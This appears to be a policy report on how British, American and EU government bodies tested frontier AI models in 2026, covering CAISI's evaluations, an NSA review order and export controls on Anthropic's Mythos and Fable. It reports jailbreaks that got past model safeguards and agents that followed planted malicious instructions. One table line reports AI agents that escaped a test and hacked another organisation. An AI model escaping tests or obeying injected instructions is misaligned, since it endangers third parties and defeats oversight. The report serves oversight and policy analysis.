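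AISI's directors have been open about these limits. In November 2026 they wrote to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and called for an international AI agreement with independent verification, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter is the clearest public example of AISI's findings reaching the top of government.

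### A tester inside a department that wants AI adopted

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the use of AI. In 2025 the department signed partnership agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that include using their models in public services. AISI describes its own research agreement with Google DeepMind as "deepening our partnership".

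This creates the conflict between buying and regulating described at the start. Because AISI keeps much of its work private, outsiders can't easily check whether pressure from ministers or companies has softened a finding.

The government responds that cooperation makes testing possible. The partnerships are memoranda of understanding, which aren't legally binding and don't commit the government to buy anything. AISI argues that working closely with developers gives it access it couldn't otherwise get, and its record partly supports this. It published an unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra more than a year after the department signed its agreement with OpenAI, and its staff claim to have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

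The opposite problem, that AISI's findings have too little influence on what the government buys, may be more common. No British department is publicly known to have chosen or rejected a frontier model because of an AISI test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set the requirements for testing AI used in critical national infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of certifiers and laboratories, could then certify private firms to do the tests. They warn against giving AISI the job of introducing AI across the public sector, because that would overstretch its technical staff.

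Their proposal would give buyers some of AISI's expertise without requiring its engineers to attend every purchasing meeting. AISI could write a test in Inspect for a common use, such as answering questions from the public, and let departments run it on each model they are offered. Departments would still need a few people of their own to adapt the test and understand the scores.

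## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In November 2023, the same month as Britain, the United States set up an institute for testing frontier models. Most of the companies it tests are American, but it has much less money and fewer staff than Britain's AISI. It has since changed its name twice. In 2026 it lost two directors, and the White House restricted what it could publish.

### Three names in three years

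The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it inside NIST, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). Its tasks included helping to write standards for testing models. A consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other groups formed around it in February 2024.

A year later the institute looked likely to close. News outlets reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss up to 500 NIST employees who were still on probation, including most of the institute's staff, because it was so new. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had just announced her departure (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). But Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing, and in June 2025 he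 re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Lutnick changed the office's job as well as its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and compares American models with those of adversaries. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That last task can conflict with testing, because a foreign regulator could cite any serious fault the office found in an American model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the focus on security but said lawmakers now had to give the office enough resources and authority.

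The center took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) described the order.

| Name | Leaders | Money | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
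| US AI Safety Institute, 2023–25 | Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2025 | $10 million in 2024 | Mostly on probation in early 2025 |
| CAISI, 2025–26 | In 2026, Collin Burns for four days and Chris Fall for three months, then an acting head | About $15 million in 2026 | About 30 |
| CAISSI, since autumn 2026 | Arvind Raman, NIST's director, as acting head | $10 million a year, not counting a loan | Further departures |

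The 2024 figure comes from EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, and is less certain than the others. If it is right, the office's regular funding hasn't grown in two years. Transformer reported that CAISI reached $15 million in 2026 only by adding half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems.

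The loan also explains why sources disagree about the funding gap with Britain. Transformer counts the loan and puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The Associated Press leaves it out and puts the figure at about eight times, in a story ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### What the agreements promise

CAISI can't order a developer to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. The agreements let the institute "receive access to major new models" before and after release, according to Brookings.

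The institute published its first two evaluations that winter. In the first, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, testers got past the model's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat them). The second covered OpenAI's o1. The institute tested that model before its release but published the findings on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the release, so customers who bought it on the first day couldn't read them.

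On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. All five companies have agreed to let the government evaluate their models before and after release, and to take part in related research. Meta is not one of the five, although a Meta model was among those that later broke into real computer systems.

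In return, the companies get free testing and knowledge they may not have. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards* presents its agreement as a way to combine government expertise with its own experience running AI at global scale. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave CNN the example of a model that might know classified information and leak it. Hardly anyone outside government could check for that. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 credits the American testers with no discoveries, but the company has said that its work with NIST produced insights about two new vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop.

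CAISI appears to have good access to frontier models. It disclosed in a July 2026 report that it had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their outer filters switched off. The models still had their refusal training, but ordinary customers get no comparable access.

The agreements give CAISI no power over how a developer responds to a bad result. The developer can fix the fault, release the model anyway or stop cooperating.

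### How CAISI scored DeepSeek

CAISI's most detailed public reports are about Chinese models, because Trump's AI plan required it to publish evaluations of them. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

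Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford objected in an essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, that CAISI had found no malicious code, back doors or data theft. He is right that a model that is easy to hijack is different from one that spies on its users. But he mainly objects to how officials framed the results, and the 94% figure still matters to anyone who wants to build an agent on DeepSeek.

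CAISI explained its method more fully in May 2026, when it reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI rented servers to run the model and tested it on nine benchmarks in five subjects. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
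| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, mostly unpublished) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Overall ability score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

The overall score uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sit papers of different difficulty. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

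p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

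CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own tests had shown V4 matching American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included some whose questions DeepSeek probably hadn't seen. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

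But the gap between the two estimates doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. The unpublished tests also measure different skills, and DeepSeek V4 may be worse at long programming jobs than at school mathematics.

The method has some weaknesses:

- DeepSeek V4's score for hacking came from one benchmark, and CAISI estimated it from a sample of the tasks.
- CAISI gave each model the same basic software and a budget of about a million tokens for each hacking or PortBench task. That makes the comparison fair, but a model might do much better with more. AISI allows up to 100 million in its simulated attacks, although the two institutes count tokens differently.
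- A single figure for the delay hides differences between subjects. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, it found overall ability like that of an American model from December 2025 but hacking ability like that of one from February 2026.

Small choices in the test setup can also change scores. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when testers left out a prompt its developer recommended.

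The safety comparisons in the GLM-5.2 report are harder to interpret. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models with no added filters, as someone would get them by downloading the weights. Both choices are realistic, but the filters may explain part of the difference in results. A department that ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers could add filters, and a criminal could remove the model's refusals entirely.

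CAISI has published findings that don't suit Lutnick's message. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But it also reported that by May 2026 DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, by up to 53%.

These reports concentrate on the models federal agencies are least likely to buy, since OMB tells them to maximise their use of American AI. An official choosing between Claude and ChatGPT has to find the American scores in a report about a Chinese model. In the GLM-5.2 report, Opus 4.8 scores 87% at fixing faults in public software, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5, but only 61% at rewriting programs, compared with 78%. A department that wanted to modernise old software could draw the wrong conclusion from the first test alone.

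NIST has served buyers better with facial recognition, a simpler technology. Brookings notes that since 2017 NIST has tested systems that developers submit voluntarily and published rankings of their accuracy for people of different ages, sexes and races.

### The events of 2026

In April 2026 CAISI got a new director, Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher. The White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, whose products Trump had ordered agencies to stop using two months earlier. The government could have dealt with the possible conflict of interest from his old job as AISI did when its chair sold his Anthropic shares.

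Chris Fall took over and announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. A few days later the announcement disappeared from the website. The Commerce Department gave no explanation, but Gold's CNN article *‘It feels like early COVID’* reported that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. Nothing suggests that the agreements ended.

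Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave classified testing of models' hacking abilities to agencies other than CAISI, including the National Security Agency (NSA). A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was meant to last while the government carried out the order, and came as officials grew more worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

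CNN's sources said the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. If that order covered purchasing, it would have cut agencies off from CAISI's advice just as they were working out how to replace their one-dollar deals.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

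Three weeks later CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, which it had finished on 8 July (CAISI, 2026). It then released a joint study with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Associated Press's statement in November that the office "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad, because NIST lists an item on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and new guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. NIST is also inviting comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks.

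NIST's list contains no report devoted to an American model since the joint evaluations with Britain in 2024. The June order may therefore have done more to prevent future such reports than to end an established series.

There is a case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers, and developers may share less about an unreleased model if they expect the results to be published. But a report can give a model's score without describing the attack. CAISI did this in its GLM-5.2 report in July, five weeks after news of the halt. On a test of writing working attacks, Mythos Preview, the model that officials were most worried about, scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

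Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick why the office still had no permanent director. An AI policy expert told CNN that "you have to be a missionary to do this job".

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published on 8 November, did not identify that office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions but said that Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report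 on the technology's risks.

The story contains no example of an altered finding. A testing body can also be close to political leaders and still publish unflattering results, as AISI did while its former technology chief advised the prime minister. The arrangement is riskier in Washington because the White House has also restricted what the office publishes. If officials did change a finding about an American model, outsiders would have no published version to compare it with.

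### Expertise without authority

In July, Transformer described CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was then Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on getting models to do what people intend. By the end of the summer, CNN described him as a former adviser to the office. This suggests that a team of 30 can lose a lot when one person leaves.

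That talent had little effect on the government's biggest decision about a model. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable. CAISI, which is part of the same department, seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concluded that the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that CAISI's evaluations mattered little. Because the evaluations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials ignored good evidence or had only inconclusive evidence.

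CAISI has a much weaker position than the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which, as the Associated Press points out, crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. CAISI can test an AI model if the developer provides access, but it can't set standards that companies must meet. In June it also lost some of its freedom to tell customers the results.

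A tester can have influence without legal power. Like CAISI, Britain's AISI can't compel companies to do anything, but the country's cyber defence agency acts on its results, and AISI's directors can write to the prime minister. CAISI's influence depends on whether senior officials choose to consult it, and in 2026 they often didn't. Much of the industry would like that to change. Many companies see CAISI as the natural contact for testing, according to CNN, and OpenAI called for a stronger office in June. Companies may value CAISI's skill, but it is also easier for them to support a tester that can't block a release.

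### Proposals to strengthen the office

No law sets out what the office must do, so a president can rename it, redirect it or close it. Members of Congress have been trying to change this since 2024, when Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and several colleagues sought to establish and fund the office through a spending bill. Transformer described two newer proposals in July 2026.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
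| --- | --- | --- |
| Status in July 2026 | Before the House science committee | Not yet introduced |
| Funding | $20 million | $100 million |
| Location | Stays in NIST while a study considers moving it | Leaves NIST but stays in the Commerce Department |
| New role | Writes its existing tasks into law | Licenses and oversees private auditors of AI models |

The $20 million is a compromise, because some members wanted more but House budget rules don't let a bill exceed a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The money would double the office's regular funding but add only a third to its 2026 total, which included the loan. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Transformer that the office could then do what it does now "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

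With $100 million, the office would have slightly more money than AISI. But the bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed this override, which nearly ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. Its sponsors, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

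Writing the office into law would make it harder to abolish and could help it recruit people who have watched two directors leave within months. But it might not have prevented the other events of 2026, because a president could still remove a director or tell staff not to publish unless Congress also protected the post and required the office to release its findings. Such a law could let the office withhold dangerous details but require it to publish at least a summary for each model that agencies can buy.

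Some lawmakers want to move the office out of the Commerce Department and into the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon. They argue that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a leading American product. Energy has national security experts and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Pentagon knows the most about military uses, but it is one of the largest customers for the models. It also spent much of 2026 in court against one of the companies it would be testing.

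## Claude Mythos and the move of model testing to the NSA

The US government had no set procedure for handling a dangerous model when Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By the end of June, the administration had imposed export controls that took two newer Anthropic models offline and asked OpenAI to limit a release. It had also assigned the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to need early review.

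### Who had access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because attackers could have used it to find unknown flaws. In late April the NSA and CAISI had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA directs the cyber defence of civilian agencies, so it had as much reason as anyone to learn what the model could do. The White House was still negotiating over access two months after President Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

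US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, had tried to avoid depending on any one developer. It was building systems that would let its operators swap one model for another, even a Chinese one.

Officials also disagreed about who should test new models. One plan would have made the Pentagon lead safety testing for AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over the testing. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) that intelligence agencies needed early access to models useful for hacking, but that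 Commerce should also have a role in AI policy.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June and gave most of the testing work to security agencies. Officials reportedly wanted national security questions about AI to stay with the traditional security bodies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets out this procedure:

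1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack, and a threshold for special treatment. They consult the Commerce Department and White House advisers.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
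4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A bank or a utility that gets the model early can use it to find and repair its own weak points.

The 30-day period is a maximum, though it is slightly longer than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gave a model to banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government could start testing on 30 January, two months before the public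 release.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

Developers can refuse to take part, and the order's section on frontier models doesn't authorise a compulsory licence. But they can't stop the NSA from classifying a model. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a developer can neither see the benchmark nor contest the result. Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

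According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, the review could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or testers run out of time. The order also relies on existing budgets, and the briefing found it unclear what resources agencies would have to build the benchmark.

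CBS News reported that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. People familiar with the matter told Gold that some companies were still confused about which models the government would review, though the White House had told major developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). That exclusion is a serious gap, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

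### The June export controls

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and before agencies had built the new testing process. Fable was the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company's staff, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the launch.

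Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, and the company notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Fortune (2026) reported. Officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model. Amodei asked for more time and information.

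The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Export controls normally require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive goods, software or know-how abroad. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter to notify Anthropic privately that it needed a licence for a particular product. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of these controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

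The letter covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't separate foreign from American users at that scale, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to S&P Global (2026). An agency that had built a service on Fable would have needed a replacement that evening. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

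Export law is poorly suited to a model that runs on its developer's servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the model's weights never leave the country, although people abroad can use it. Officials could treat that use as an export, but whether the law clearly supports this is still disputed.

The two sides also described the danger differently. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the administration said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full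 hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same without a jailbreak. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a group of leading cybersecurity experts also argued that weaker models had the same problem.

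Giving the same hacking tasks to jailbroken Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.5 could have largely settled this. If Fable scored like Mythos, the administration's alarm was justified, and if it scored like GPT-5.5, Anthropic was right that the jailbreak added little. CAISI was able to make such comparisons, as it did for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in its July report.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He noted in his letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what that meant, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls.

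CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had trained a new filter, which the company said would block the reported technique 99.9% of the time but would also flag more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also said CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the ban. But the account comes from Anthropic, and strong safeguards can still have a dangerous flaw.

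### Who decided, and on whose advice

Lutnick signed the letter, but Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing, had handled Amazon's warning. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Cairncross's head of policy and Sriram Krishnan, a main author of the administration's AI policy, were both about to leave. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings in Washington the week after the ban.

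In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not done a formal review of the decision, because an is-informed letter doesn't require one.

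The public record includes a quick check by the NSA and a reference to CAISI, but no written assessment of what the jailbreak let people do. The letter came only a day after Jassy's call. This fits Transformer's conclusion that CAISI's evaluations mattered little.

If officials believed that anyone could turn Fable into Mythos, they had a reason to hurry, because each day of further study left the model in the hands of possible attackers. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said the government had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to cooperate, and that officials described the controls as a last resort. These arguments defend a temporary block better than they defend not publishing the reasons for it once the emergency was over. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private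 letters to individual companies.

Gold reported that officials also wanted OpenAI to limit its newest and strongest model to government-approved partners at first. The model was evidently GPT-5.6. OpenAI objected that this wasn't sustainable, but the two sides resolved the matter, and the company released GPT-5.6 to the public in July.

A company that had just seen Anthropic lose two products would find such a request hard to refuse. At the July hearing, a Democrat asked how the government would get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the June order.

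### The NSA as tester and customer

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." He didn't disclose whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government network or using a model to test the security of classified networks.

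The NSA was already trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One. A presidential memorandum of 5 June tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA could therefore benefit if a powerful model stayed off the market while its own staff could use it. Its director wants the models for the agency and also decides which ones need special treatment, though nobody has shown that this potential benefit affected a decision.

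In December the news site Axios reported that this review had gone further than the public knew. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA sometimes slowed unreleased ones. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He didn't name the models or give reasons, so Fable, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 may be among them.

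If the account is right, the voluntary programme has become more like a licensing scheme. The order doesn't authorise officials to make approval compulsory, but it leaves other legal powers intact, including export controls. Officials could therefore reject a model by asking the developer to hold it back, then sending a letter like Lutnick's if the developer refuses.

VandeHei also wrote that only the NSA has the technical skill and staff to attack the safeguards of top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Maryland, and few institutions know as much about breaking into foreign networks. That knowledge helps testers judge whether an attack that a model devised would work against a well-defended target.

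But most people at the headquarters aren't AI evaluators, and it's hard to tell from the total how many are. CAISI is tiny by comparison, but its staff are among the best technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer. Some of Gold's sources argued that CAISI was the only agency properly staffed for the work, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing.

Neither CAISI's supporters nor the NSA's can justify giving model testing to their agency alone. CAISI tested Fable's repaired safeguards in June, and the NSA can better judge classified threats. Gold reported that the two agencies already work together, which makes more sense than choosing between them.

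### What developers told the government about encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its security depends on mathematical problems that would take an attacker far too long to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet.

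The companies had not broken the encryption, but VandeHei reported that they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also reported that Google had made similar progress to a lesser extent. The findings don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and which NIST designed to withstand quantum computers.

The companies had told the government months earlier. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to switch to the newer standards, sooner than the companies had expected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that conflicting warnings unsettled markets that week. Officials and developers coordinated their statements to calm people. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

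The government's main alarms about frontier models in 2026 depended heavily on what companies chose to report.

| Discovery | Who found it | How it became known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Anthropic | Anthropic announced it in April |
| The Fable jailbreak | Amazon | Amazon told Anthropic, then the White House |
| A system of AI agents that escaped a test and hacked another organisation | OpenAI | OpenAI disclosed it in July |
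| Weaknesses in encryption | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google | The companies told the NSA and CAISI |

The NSA may have known more than the table suggests. It is the government's code-breaking agency and would probably have kept the encryption weaknesses secret if it had already found them. But VandeHei wrote that the companies' progress "spooked" the agency, which suggests that at least the speed surprised it.

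The June order might not have revealed the encryption findings. A developer decides when to ask for a review of an unfinished model. The 30-day window depends on a planned release, and a company could use a research model for months without planning one. The NSA is now considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant AI-assisted code-breaking result, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. This suggests that the agency does not already have a dependable right to see such results.

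Expertise still mattered once the reports arrived. The NSA's cryptographers could turn a difficult mathematical result into practical advice for organisations that had never heard of it. An agency without cryptographers would have had to ask the companies how serious the result was.

The NSA's other proposals could reduce what it learns. Reuters' sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused AI-assisted cryptography research at the NSA's request, though VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do the sensitive work. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign, and one source warned that the government could classify a foreign cryptographer's work and then forbid its author from reading it.

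Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The joint statement was more critical, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A pause makes sense while defenders replace a weak system, but a long one would leave the NSA's rivals to find the next weakness first.

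### How much of the standard needs to be secret

Like NIST's unpublished tests, a hidden benchmark is harder to cheat on, and developers can't easily keep a model just below a threshold they don't know. Publishing good tasks may also reveal weaknesses in real systems, or show foreign governments what the NSA finds difficult. The companies made a similar judgement about encryption when they withheld their methods to give defenders time.

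Secrecy may also encourage developers to share more. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

Nobody outside the government can see the NSA's tests, so outsiders can't detect mistakes in them. Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no independent experts to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluations. A threshold set too low would delay harmless models, while one set too high would let dangerous ones through, and a developer that disagreed would have no evidence to check. Congress would also struggle to tell whether the NSA treated a company in dispute with the Pentagon more strictly than its competitors.

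The NSA could publish much about its testing while keeping its tasks and scores secret. It could describe in general terms what a covered model can do, such as taking over a defended company network without help, and how a developer can challenge a result. It could also report how many models it has reviewed and how many developers have delayed a release.

The rules for choosing trusted partners need even less secrecy. A trusted partner can repair its systems with a model its competitors can't yet use, but there are no published criteria for qualifying. The Federation's report proposes that NIST write them. An attacker would learn almost nothing about hacking from requirements such as running critical infrastructure and keeping the model secure.

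## The European AI Office as an enforcer

British and American testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand access to a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. But the Office had only about 145 staff that summer, and half of them worked outside its safety and compliance teams.

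### What the law allows

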